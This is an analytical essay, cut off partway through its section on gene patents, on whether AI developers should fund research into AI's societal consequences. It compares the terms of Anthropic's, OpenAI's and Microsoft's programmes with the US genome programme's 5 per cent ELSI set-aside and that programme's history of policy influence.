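# Should frontier AI developers fund research on the societal consequences of AI, and does such funding work?

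## What is research on societal consequences, and what would count as it working?

Societal-consequences research is the study of how a technology affects work, law, institutions and relationships, and who gains or loses from it. Governments have funded it for decades. Since 1990 the United States has reserved part of its genome research budget for such questions, and from 1972 to 1995 Congress had an office that examined new technologies. Companies that build advanced AI models now fund it too. People disagree about whether they should, and about whether such funding has ever changed a decision. To make progress on either question, we need to define what the research includes and what success would look like.

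### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Technical safety research, product research and lobbying are closely related to research on societal consequences, and the same company may pay for all of them. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what someone would do with the result.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has examples of each. Anthropic (2026) shared a review of the evidence on worker retraining programmes by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, who works at the company. The review is societal-consequences research because a government could use it to decide which schemes to fund, while no engineer would alter a model because of it. Anthropic's work on multi-agent systems is technical safety research. Its staff identified tendencies in current models that can cause unexpected failures across a whole system of AI agents, and the people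 who build such systems are mostly the ones who can fix this. Anthropic was doing product research when it tested whether Claude could design protein binders from scratch, because a laboratory would use the result to decide whether to adopt the tool. Designing binders is a step in making protein-based drugs that has taken specialists weeks or months per target.

Anthropic's donation to Public First Action, an advocacy group, belongs with lobbying rather than research because it supports a position already taken and won't produce findings. Anthropic described the gift as a way to draw attention to an urgent policy debate.

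In practice, organisations mix these categories. The Anthropic Institute, which the company announced in March 2026, combines the team that stress-tests Anthropic's models with its economists and the researchers who study how people use AI. The institute's agenda includes how anyone will become an expert if AI takes over the tasks on which junior staff used to learn, and how to measure the speed of AI research. Only the first question is plainly about societal consequences, so counting the institute's whole budget as spending on such research would overstate the amount.

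### Three ways to pay for it

A set-aside is a share of a science project's budget that a government reserves in advance. The best-known case is the taxpayer-funded programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) at the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Congress requires the institute to devote at least 5 per cent of its budget for outside research to ELSI work, which came to $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

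Scholars choose most of the questions studied in NHGRI's programme on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genomics. Under *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026), they propose their own projects within four broad areas, one of which covers norms, values and beliefs about genomics. They may use statistics, qualitative fieldwork, legal analysis or moral argument. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, put such investigator-initiated work at 68 per cent of the programme's roughly $22 million in 2020.

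No one is clearly responsible for acting on the results. The programme's advisers wrote in 2003 that the institute had no mandate to oversee policy, and suggested that scholars build the knowledge and the institute's policy office pass it on. Nearly two decades later, Dolan and colleagues were still urging funders to be clear about who is responsible.

A legislature can instead keep its own office. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) through *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, after concluding that neither the federal agencies nor its own existing mechanisms could supply timely, independent information about the effects of technology. Technology assessment is structured analysis, for decision-makers, of a technology's likely effects and the options for dealing with them. Congress paid for the office, and members of Congress largely controlled what it studied. A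 committee chairman could request a study, either on his own account or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The OTA's board, made up of six senators and six representatives with equal numbers from each party, could also request one, and the director could initiate one after consulting the board.

The finished assessment went back to the committee that had asked for it, which could act on the findings but had no duty to. In the Act, Congress committed only to using the information "whenever appropriate, as one factor" in weighing the matters before it.

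A company can pay its own staff, outside scholars, or both to do this research. At the Anthropic Institute, staff drew up their questions with colleagues across the company and with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep Anthropic working for the long-term benefit of humanity. For outside work, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million and names five priority areas. OpenAI (2026) asked external researchers in June for projects that begin with an important economic question about AI. It may then invite applicants whose proposals fit its current priorities to a follow-up conversation, so the company decides which of the scholars' questions go ahead.

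It is less clear who should act on this research than on research done for a legislature. Anthropic promises that its institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", and it also addresses the findings to governments, other organisations and the public. It needs both audiences because a developer can change what it releases and when, but cannot rewrite the tax code or run a national retraining scheme. Only a government could act on the answers to many of the economic questions on the institute's agenda.

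### Four steps, and why each is harder to prove

Four steps lie between a grant and a benefit: researchers publish a study, a decision-maker uses it (uptake), the decision changes, and people's lives change as a result. Anthropic assumed a similar sequence when it introduced its Economic Futures Program, expecting better data to enable better research, which would inform better policy.

An invented case shows what it takes to establish each step. Suppose an AI developer pays two economists to study insurance clerks who lost their jobs to an AI system. They find that clerks who had two months' warning got new work sooner. A state legislature then passes a law requiring such warning. The share of displaced workers in the state who find a job within six months rises from 50% in the year before the law to 60% in the year after.

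Anyone can confirm that a study was published by looking it up. Confirming its uptake requires documents or witnesses, such as a committee report that cites the study or an aide who remembers reading it. Even then, citations can mislead, since one legislator may cite a study only because it supports a view she already held, and another may learn of the finding secondhand and never cite it.

Any claim that the study changed the decision depends on the counterfactual, which is what the legislature would have done without the study. Perhaps a trade union had campaigned for the same law for three years and already had most of the votes it needed. The legislature voted only once, so nobody can observe how it would have voted otherwise.

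The effect on lives needs a counterfactual of its own. Suppose that in a neighbouring state, with no such law, the share who found work rose from 50 to 58 in the same year because hiring picked up everywhere. If the two states were otherwise alike, the law accounts for 2 of the 10 extra jobs. The study's share is smaller again. If it raised the chance that the bill would pass from 60 per cent to 80 per cent, its expected contribution is

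(0.8 − 0.6) × 2 = 0.4 jobs per 100 displaced workers.

The apparent gain was 10. All the facts are correct, but the 60 per cent is a guess that no later evidence can check. The error can also go the other way. If the neighbouring state's figure had dropped to 40 while the first state's stayed at 50, the law would have saved ten jobs per hundred, but the state's own statistics would have shown no change.

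Because of this difficulty, policy scholars often measure an earlier step instead. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, which analyzes how policy experiments influence politicians, focuses on decision-makers' views because so many variables interact that an effect on the decisions themselves is hard to demonstrate. It also separates "concrete" use, where a finding directly influences a particular decision, from "conceptual" use, where ideas gradually become part of a policy community's thinking. Conceptual use is real uptake, but a search for citations in the year after publication would miss most of it.

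A stronger objection comes from Dolan and colleagues, who argue that it would be a mistake to require ELSI programmes to show a direct impact on policy. They say that before the genome programme there was almost no literature to draw on in thinking about the social effects of a new technology, and somebody had to build one. That is a fair defence of a single project, or of a field in its early years. It is a weaker defence of a programme justified by a promise to prepare society for a technology, because good articles do not prepare anyone if no official, judge or executive ever uses them.

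Research that has no effect beyond publication is decorative, whatever its quality or its funder's motives. That label is provisional, because a study can go unread for ten years and then matter a great deal when a court or committee needs it. Company research is harder to assess because an internal memo can change a product without being published. Such a memo may have done more good than a journal article, but outsiders cannot tell, so a company that wants credit for it has to show its evidence.

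### Why sound work goes unused

In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) concluded that people act on information only when it is salient, credible and legitimate. They based this widely borrowed explanation on studies of environmental advice, covering groundwater management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, international crop research and North Atlantic fisheries.

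Salience is relevance to a choice the decision-maker faces, at the time she faces it. Farmers, for example, need to know when the rain will come as well as how much to expect. Credibility is technical adequacy, which most users cannot judge for themselves, so they rely on proxies such as which experts took part and whether the organisation has been right before. Legitimacy is the perception that the process was fair and took account of the people it affects.

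All three depend on the audience's judgment. A peer-reviewed survey of an aquifer can be credible to state officials and worthless to a landowner who thinks the surveyors do not understand local conditions. Strength in two does not make up for weakness in the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for instance, addressed questions that held little interest for its intended readers, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, and they largely ignored it. In its early years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put its effort into credibility, and participants from developing countries objected that the assessment lacked their scientists and perspectives.

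The three often conflict. Researchers who consult officials about what to study will ask more useful questions, but they will seem less independent of those officials. If they protect their reputation by keeping their distance and relying on peer review, they lose touch with what people need to know. Inviting more groups to take part makes the process fairer, but those groups may redefine the problem until it no longer matches the original audience's concerns. The group's journal article of the following year, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), reports that "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others".

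In south-west Nebraska, farmers and water managers chose the questions for a model of the aquifer, such as how a cap on pumping would change the rate of depletion. Federal and university scientists built the model and still put it through peer review. A district water manager and a county agricultural adviser acted as go-betweens, and each answered to both local people and a state institution. In parts of Texas without such go-betweens, Cash and colleagues found that local managers were ready to regulate pumping in the late 1990s but had no convincing model to show their constituents.

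This evidence comes from case studies and has their usual weaknesses. The studies did not measure the attributes on any scale, and they report only that thresholds exist, not where they lie. The reasoning may also be circular, because advice that people took will tend to look salient in hindsight. The scheme is therefore more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting a success.

*Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) earned credibility and legitimacy over most of a decade but was closed because it lacked salience, as too few members of Congress ever used it. Researchers inside an AI company start with an advantage the OTA lacked, because they work beside the people who make decisions and can find out which questions matter to them this month. But that closeness gives everyone outside the company a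 reason to doubt the researchers' answers, and if they bring in critics or trade unions to help choose the questions, their own executives may stop reading their work.

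## What do AI developers pay for now?

As of December 2026, at least four AI developers pay for research on the societal consequences of AI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese companies may do so too. Most of the programmes began in 2026, so there are few results to judge yet. But the published terms already determine much of how close the researchers will be to the company and who will hear what they find.

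### Where the money goes

Anthropic funds research by its own staff and by outsiders. The Anthropic Institute opened in March 2026 with about 30 staff under Jack Clark, a co-founder whose new title is Head of Public Benefit. Its four research areas are economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems in the wild, and AI-driven R&D (the use of AI to develop better AI). Anthropic recruited Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, to lead work on AI and the rule of law, and the economist Anton Korinek to study how very powerful AI could change economic activity. Anthropic did not announce a budget for the institute at the launch.

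Anthropic's $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund, announced in July, supports work by people outside the company. Anthropic struggled to manage many small grants in an earlier version of the programme, so it now plans to spend at least $1 million on each project, and usually $5 million to $30 million. At those usual sizes, the fund would support roughly 7 to 40 projects. The largest would each cost more than the genome institute's whole ELSI programme spends in a year.

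Money on that scale can pay for field trials. Anthropic suggests paying people a livable income for long enough to see how it affects their families and use of time, or offering guaranteed public-service jobs to the long-term unemployed. Another idea is a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands its training schemes to see whether they still work when large numbers of people need them at once.

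OpenAI's own programmes are much smaller. Its Economic Research Exchange gives each selected project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant. Projects last up to a year, so each can receive at most $115,000.

In August OpenAI divided $1 million among 14 policy projects, about $71,000 each, and offered up to $1 million in credits for using its models. More than 400 people and organisations had applied, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will jointly prepare plans for low, moderate and high job disruption. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. Some of the 14 projects don't study AI's societal consequences. A São Paulo hospital, for instance, will test a prototype for organising patient records, which is closer to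 product research.

OpenAI's largest grants, $5 million in total and up to $1 million each, are for research on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI planned to notify the winners on 13 November (*Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026).

Microsoft runs a fellowship scheme called the AI Economy Institute. *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* lists 23 researchers for the third round and reports more than 800 proposals since the scheme began, but doesn't give funding amounts. Google pays through its charitable arm, Google.org, which opened the Digital Futures Fund in 2023 with $20 million for think tanks and universities.

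The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a $250 million programme, which is larger than Anthropic's fund. Separately, the company has promised more than $250 million through 2027 for outside scientific research, as Axios reported in *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). That money supports science in general, and the free access Axios described is for mathematicians and scientists rather than people who study AI.

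Anthropic also has larger sums that are not research budgets. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5 per cent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that Anthropic wholly owns. That stake would be worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation of its May funding round. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to groups of people, and Anthropic names job disruption as one problem that may need "bolder approaches" than its $200 million research fund. Some of this money could end up paying for research, but its purpose is much wider. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company also recorded a $2 billion charge that quarter for matching its employees' charitable donations, which is ten times the research fund.

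### Who chooses the questions and the grantees

The sums say little about independence. The other terms matter more, and they vary even within one company.

| Programme | Who picks the grantees | Internal data for outsiders | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Economic Futures Research Fund | Not stated in the agenda | Not stated in the agenda | Public updates at milestones preferred; no review rule in the agenda |
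| OpenAI, Economic Research Exchange | OpenAI | Approved usage data, under a confidentiality agreement | Through OpenAI's review |
| OpenAI, policy grants | OpenAI | None mentioned | Results due in 2027; no review rule in the announcement |
| OpenAI, teen development grants | OpenAI's internal experts and advisers | None mentioned | Encouraged but optional; final report goes to OpenAI |
| Microsoft, AI Economy Institute | Microsoft | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |

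In all five the company writes the list of topics, whereas scholars choose most of the questions in the genome institute's ELSI programme. The companies' lists still include questions whose honest answers could cost the funder money. OpenAI invites work on market concentration, bargaining power and dependence on platforms, which are awkward subjects for a company with a billion users. Anthropic wants to know who would bear the cost of taxes on computing or automation. Its institute's agenda includes whether AI companies, working with government, could slow the spread of AI sector by sector, much as a central bank uses interest rates against inflation, and whether the public would gain.

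Still, the company that lists the topics also decides which proposals to accept. For the teen grants, OpenAI will consider whether people could trust a project's results, including any that AI companies would not like. That is a good criterion, and few funders write it down. But OpenAI will also consider how well the project complements its internal research agenda, and it may give preference to research involving ChatGPT. OpenAI staff will weigh these criteria with advisers not named in the announcement.

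OpenAI presents its policy grants as a way for others to test, challenge and build on the proposals in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which it published in April 2026. Its global affairs department, which promotes the company's views to governments, announced the awards, so the grants are close to the line between research and lobbying. But the recipients include organisations from across the American political spectrum, as Chalfant noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026), and some of them are unlikely to agree with each other, let alone with OpenAI.

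Anthropic's fund is more open in one respect, as the company says it welcomes ambitious proposals outside its five priorities, though it is more likely to pay for those within them. Only universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits may apply, which rules out a scholar working alone. The $1 million minimum also rules out most small critical projects, such as a legal analysis or a few months of interviews, unless a larger organisation bundles them.

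### What outsiders can see

A company's most valuable contribution may be its records of how people use its products, which no government agency has. Anthropic admits in *Enabling independent research* that outside researchers have poor options. They can rely on analyses that AI companies publish, which often address the companies' questions rather than the researchers', or on public datasets, which lean towards casual use.

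In spring 2026 Anthropic tried a better arrangement, in which three outside groups designed and ran their own studies of Claude usage through Anthropic Insights, the privacy-preserving tool its staff use for such studies. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists the groups as a language technology laboratory at Stanford, a laboratory at Oxford that studies how people process information, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Because this was a small pilot with partners Anthropic chose itself, it shows that the arrangement is technically possible, but not whether researchers unknown to the company could get access to study an unwelcome question.

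OpenAI built its Exchange around data. Applicants must explain how a particular signal from the use of OpenAI's tools would help answer their question, and do the analysis themselves or through their own assistant. The company will share approved product and usage data under a confidentiality agreement, but rules out conversation data "under any circumstances". Privacy is a sound reason for that limit, but it means a researcher could count how often teachers use ChatGPT, for example, without learning from the conversations what they talk to it about.

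Some research requires even more access. Researchers who study AI itself have asked for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training data. Axios pointed out that OpenAI's offer to academics includes neither. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to the weights helps prevent misuse.

For now, developers' own staff can do research that outsiders cannot. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company itself. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. The researchers followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new tools. They also found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

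The study found that junior posts now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. Publishing this potentially unflattering result is some evidence that the institute is keeping its promise to report candidly. But the study covers one unusual company with many staff who are enthusiastic about its product, and outsiders could not have run it and cannot easily repeat it.

### Who can hold back a result

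If an economist at the Exchange found that firms stop hiring graduates soon after they adopt ChatGPT, she would have to put the finding through an agreed review before publishing it. OpenAI says she would keep her independence in design and analysis. The review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are ordinary conditions for using a company's data. The fourth could mean adding a paragraph on the study's limits, or it could mean months of argument about whether the finding is fair. The request for proposals sets no deadline for the review and leaves open whether OpenAI may refuse approval. Its terms are all preliminary, so the signed contracts may be clearer, whether in the researcher's favor or OpenAI's.

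She could also meet her obligations without publishing anything, because the Exchange requires at least one written output, which can be a memo. She must share her interim findings with OpenAI's economists, so the company would know what she had found even if no one else did.

The teen grants raise a similar problem without the data. Each team must give OpenAI an update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and later a final report on its results and their limitations. OpenAI strongly encourages teams to publish in a journal, as a preprint or as a public report, but does not require it. The announcement does not give OpenAI a right to review or delay papers, although grantees may have to sign further terms. It also does not guarantee that the public will see the reports that OpenAI receives. If a team reports a worrying finding to OpenAI but runs out of time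 to publish it, OpenAI will have evidence that parents and regulators do not.

Anthropic, by contrast, is looking for partners who will share what they learn publicly at key milestones, before the final paper, because it thinks early evidence may do more good than a full answer that comes too late. That is sensible given how fast the technology moves. But it is a preference about partners, and the agenda contains no promise that Anthropic will stay out of the decision to publish.

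None of the announcements contains a simple rule such as "the grantee may publish whatever she finds, after a privacy check of at most 30 days," which would remove most of these doubts.

### Who has to respond

None of them includes a duty to respond either, meaning a rule that a named decision-maker must answer a finding publicly by a deadline, by acting on it or explaining why not. OpenAI wants its Exchange to create "tight feedback loops" between evidence and what the company learns, and it expects the teen researchers to make recommendations to technology providers where their findings support them, but it doesn't promise a reply in either case.

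The Anthropic Institute comes closest, because its work can reach people with power. Anthropic expects that work to become an important input for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. In July the Trust added Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, so at least one trustee can critically assess the institute's economic research.

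This route has limits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Trustees are also free to disregard the institute's papers.

Two smaller arrangements could help the research findings get used. Zoë Hitzig, one of the institute's founding hires, who previously studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, is responsible for connecting the economic research to the training and development of models. Anthropic has also begun to report on itself annually, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with commentary from the Trust. These reports could show what the company did about its researchers' findings, if Anthropic chose to include it.

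### Five per cent of Anthropic's research

The $200 million is about eight and a half times what the genome institute spent on ELSI research in fiscal 2023, but it looks much smaller next to Anthropic's own spending. The 5 per cent of its budget that Congress requires the institute to spend on ELSI research is a benchmark for measuring how much smaller.

The calculation needs a figure for Anthropic's research spending, and the company's computing bill can stand in for it. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm that draws on the company's filings. If spending continued at that average rate, the bill for the year would be

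18.8 × 12/9 ≈ $25.1 billion.

Only part of this bill is for research, since it also covers running Claude for paying customers. The research share is the largest unknown, and Anthropic has not said over how many years it will spend the $200 million. The next table therefore gives results for three research shares, with the pledge spread over one, two or four years.

| Research share of the computing bill | 5% of research spending, per year | Pledge over 1 year ($200m) | Over 2 years ($100m a year) | Over 4 years ($50m a year) |
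|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $313m | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 50% | $627m | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 100% | $1,254m | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The last three columns give the pledge as a percentage of research spending, and all the figures are below 5 per cent. If half of Anthropic's computing bill goes to research and it spends the pledge over two years, which seems quick for large field trials, it has pledged about a sixth of what the genome rule would require. It would meet the rule only if it spent the whole pledge within a year and used less than 16 per cent of its computing for research.

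The stand-in leaves out researchers' pay, which is part of the rest of the $34.5 billion in expenses that MarketWatch reported for the same nine months (*Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). Including it would make the pledge look smaller. But the third quarter included $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026), so a normal year's bill might be lower for the same amount of work.

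The pledge also excludes the Anthropic Institute. If its 30 staff cost $1 million each a year, which is only a guess, they would add $30 million and raise the middle-case total from a sixth of the 5 per cent to about a fifth. Some of them test models for dangerous abilities, so counting all 30 as researchers on societal consequences is generous.

Growth in computing spending matters more than any of these adjustments. A sum of $200 million would have been 4.6 per cent of Anthropic's $4.4 billion computing bill for the first nine months of 2025, but was 1.1 per cent of the bill for the same months of 2026. A fixed pledge becomes a smaller share of spending as the company's computing bill grows, whereas a set-aside grows with its project.

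Five per cent is not necessarily the right share for an AI company. The genome rule applies to a public budget for outside research, whereas Anthropic's computing bill is a commercial cost that includes a lot of routine engineering. Applying the rule to only half of that bill would still give about $627 million a year for societal-consequences research, some 27 times the ELSI programme in fiscal 2023, and there are probably too few good researchers to spend it well. A company could reasonably start with a lower share and raise it as the field grows, but Anthropic has committed to a sum rather than a share.

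## Did the genome project's reserved budget change anything?

The genome institute's 5 per cent rule began with James Watson's answer to a reporter's question at a press conference in October 1988. Watson, who had shared in the discovery of DNA's structure, was about to lead the genome project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. He promised that the project would spend part of its budget studying its own effects on society.

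The research has included more than 600 projects, and the institute credits it with helping to bring about a federal law against genetic discrimination, a Supreme Court ruling on gene patents and a national policy on sharing genetic data. It probably played some part in all three, but its influence is much easier to establish for the rules on how scientists treat research subjects than for the law or the ruling.

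### How the money came to be reserved

Congress did not impose the rule, although people often assume it did. Juengst, a bioethicist who ran the programme from 1990 to 1994, writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that the congressional subcommittee that funds NIH was as surprised by Watson's announcement as the scientists were. He recalls that two official planning studies had already listed the likely problems, such as the use of test results to deny people opportunities. But nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay for studying them.

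Some of Watson's colleagues thought the reserved budget was a waste. At a briefing in 1990, one senior NIH official asked why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson answered that the public was already worried, and the official asked why he wanted to draw more attention to those worries.

The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, made no such promise until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. It then committed 3 per cent of its own genome budget. NIH also began at 3 per cent and, according to Dolan and colleagues, reached 5 per cent in 1991. A 1993 law required NIH's genome centre, which became an institute in 1997, to spend "not less than 5 percent" on ethical and legal issues, and named patents as one of them.

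NIH spent $1.57 million on the programme in 1990 and $18 million in 2013. *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The ELSI Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014) puts the total by then at nearly $317 million. NIH spent about $23 million in 2021 and slightly more in 2023.

The institute has treated the legal minimum as a target. From 2018 to 2021 it spent between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent of its budget for outside research on ELSI work each year. *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* (Hanna, 1995) reports that Watson had once talked of 10 per cent by 1996. But because the minimum is a percentage, it rose by $2.3 million as the institute's budget for outside research grew from $391 million in 2018 to $437 million in 2021.

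In May 2026 NHGRI proposed renewing its main calls for ELSI research with only minor changes. According to its renewal notice, scholars could apply for up to three years of funding to explore a question, or up to five years for a larger study.

On the same day, the programme's advisers reported in NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) that the institute had lost its communications staff, could not update its website and did not know whether it would keep one. They suggested office hours, more email and the mailing lists of professional societies as substitutes. They also thought it imperative that the institute tell researchers that it still valued ELSI work and still had money for it. The 1993 law protects the grants, but not the staff who publicise the programme and its findings.

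### The fight over policy work

At first the programme's staff gave out grants, while a Working Group of outside experts in law, ethics, genetics and medicine advised both agencies. Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist, chaired the group. After Representative David Obey pressed Watson for practical results, Watson urged the group to be "proactive". In 1990 it chose four policy subjects: the introduction of new genetic tests, privacy, discrimination, and education. It set up a task force on insurance in 1991 and later another on genetic testing.

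Hanna, a policy consultant, described the group as seven people with no authority to make policy and no clear route to those who had it. At a 1991 hearing, a congressman asked how a recommendation for a new law would reach Congress. The NIH director replied that any report would be public, but that the proposal itself would go up through the health department and, if appropriate, to the White House. In 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that no process existed for turning the research into recommendations, and called for a separate advisory commission.

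Francis Collins, the geneticist who succeeded Watson in 1993, at first strengthened the group. He paid for two staff members from the budget for his centre's own laboratories and widened the membership. Lori Andrews, a law professor, became chair in 1995. But early the next year Collins vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, and Andrews resigned in February.

She accused the centre of interfering with the group's budget and its position statements. She also said that Collins had begun to "stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without its agreement. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". Troy Duster, the sociologist who replaced Andrews for a time, wanted the group to be independent of the centre. He also called the division of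 money between science and its social consequences absurd, and suggested 50:50 instead of 95:5.

On 30 April 1996 Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed a committee to review the Working Group. The committee reported in December that the group's task was too broad for any single body, and that a centre for mapping genes was the wrong place to make policy on health insurance or employment. Its members noted serious concerns about the group's lack of resources and independence, and about staff who did not share essential information with the group. They also pointed out that the task force on genetic testing was technically a subcommittee of a subcommittee of an advisory council within one NIH centre.

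They recommended splitting the work. A small committee would oversee the grants, NIH would coordinate research ethics across its institutes, and a new advisory committee on genetics and public policy would report to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The remaining members of the Working Group resigned because they expected this change.

Dolan and colleagues offer two readings of these events. Collins may have ordered the review to get rid of a group whose agenda did not match NIH's, or the review may simply have moved the policy work to other committees, where it continued. Boyer and McEwen, who both directed the programme, favour something like the second reading in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, and describe the review as part of routine five-year planning.

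The review is hard to see as "routine", since Collins appointed the reviewers within three months of Andrews's resignation. He may well have been glad to see the group go, but the reviewers did not act like people he had chosen to get rid of it. They repeated Andrews's complaint about independence and asked for a policy committee that Collins would not control. One of them, Stephen Hilgartner, was a sociologist who had written about how the genome project set its priorities.

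The health department set up its committee in 1998, and a broader successor lasted until 2011. Meanwhile, the genome programme's own advisers limited themselves to reviewing grants and suggesting priorities. The people who chose the research now belonged to a different organisation from those who advised on policy.

Some critics suspected that Watson had never wanted the Working Group to achieve anything. Their evidence is Andrews's account of a genetics policy meeting. She says he told the meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", and that would get things wrong if it did act. She also says he had wanted Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star, to lead it.

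Andrews had reason to think badly of the programme, and Watson may have been joking. Hanna reports that Watson was keen to include Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist sceptical of the genome project, and urged the group to go beyond discussion and seek money for trials of cystic fibrosis screening. This suggests that, although he may have seen ELSI as a political cost of the genome project, he wanted the money to fund something useful.

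### Insurance and employment

The insurance task force had members from insurers, consumer groups, state regulators and ELSI grantees. It advised that nobody should lose health cover because of past, present or future health, including genetic information, and that everyone should have access to basic care. Wexler explained this at an awards dinner to Hillary Clinton, who was leading the White House's work on health reform. According to Juengst, Clinton made the argument part of her public case, and the administration put the recommendations into its 1993 bill. It is therefore fairly certain that the administration took up the advice, although this account comes from Juengst, who ran the programme.

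The bill failed, but in 1996 Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, under which a genetic test result in someone who is not ill does not count as a pre-existing condition. Dolan and colleagues treat the task force as an upstream contributor to this clause, and it may have been. But Hanna points out that the insurers' own trade associations, the Office of Technology Assessment and the Institute of Medicine were all studying the same problem, and that the Institute of Medicine did so partly with ELSI money. The Clinton administration also had reasons unrelated to genetics for wanting universal cover. Nobody has shown that the law would have lacked the clause without the task force.

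The case for influence is stronger in employment, because the regulator initially rejected the Working Group's recommendations. In 1991 the group wrote to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment rules in the Americans with Disabilities Act, asking it to protect workers from genetic discrimination, limit medical examinations of new employees to what the job required, and protect genetic privacy. The commission adopted none of these recommendations, arguing that a genetic risk was not an existing disability.

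Three years of negotiation followed between the commission, ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department. In March 1995 the commission issued guidance that the Act covers people who suffer discrimination at work because of a genetic predisposition. *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000), an official evaluation written by outside experts for NHGRI, called the programme's efforts instrumental in this. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI with influencing Congress to extend the Act, but the change came from the commission, which reinterpreted it. The Working Group started the argument but did not win it alone. The request, the refusal and the reversal are all on record, which is rare in this field.

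Congress went further in 2008 with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. In *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*, a brochure for researchers, NHGRI staff write that ELSI scholarship "contributed momentum" to the Act. This modest claim is probably true. The Department of Energy funded a 1992 study of genetic discrimination that other scholars had cited 138 times by 2000. George Annas of Boston University also used the department's money to draft a model privacy law, which stimulated much activity in state legislatures but did not lead to a federal privacy law. In 1995 ELSI staff and breast cancer campaigners published recommendations in *Science* against the misuse of genetic information.

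Patients' groups also campaigned for the Act for more than a decade, and Collins spoke up for it in Congress. He had helped search for a breast cancer gene and, according to Juengst, felt personally responsible for putting thousands of women at risk of discrimination. Genome scientists had a practical interest in the Act too, since people who fear for their insurance are less likely to volunteer their DNA. The House passed it by 414 votes to 1 and the Senate by 95 to 0, so ELSI research cannot have decided the final vote. If the research mattered, it did so in the 1990s, by helping politicians recognise genetic discrimination as a problem.

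The programme's own insurance task force had argued against this kind of law. It thought policymakers should stop separating genetic from other medical information, because most diseases have both genetic and environmental causes. Congress based the 2008 Act on that separation. In 2009 insurers in most states could still turn down an individual applicant who had breast cancer, but not a healthy one who carried a gene for it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which barred health insurers from refusing people for being ill, came closer to the task force's advice. The institute does not list that law among its examples of influence.

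It is not known how many people the 2008 Act has protected, partly because nobody knew how common genetic discrimination was beforehand. The evaluators said in 2000 that the programme had been less successful at funding studies that systematically measured it. A low number of cases today could mean that the Act works or that insurers and employers seldom discriminated before it.

### Gene patents

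The company Myriad Genetics held patents on two genes whose mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene merely by isolating it, though synthetic copies may qualify. The decision overturned an accepted practice, so unlike the 2008 Act, it did not reflect what most people in power already agreed on.

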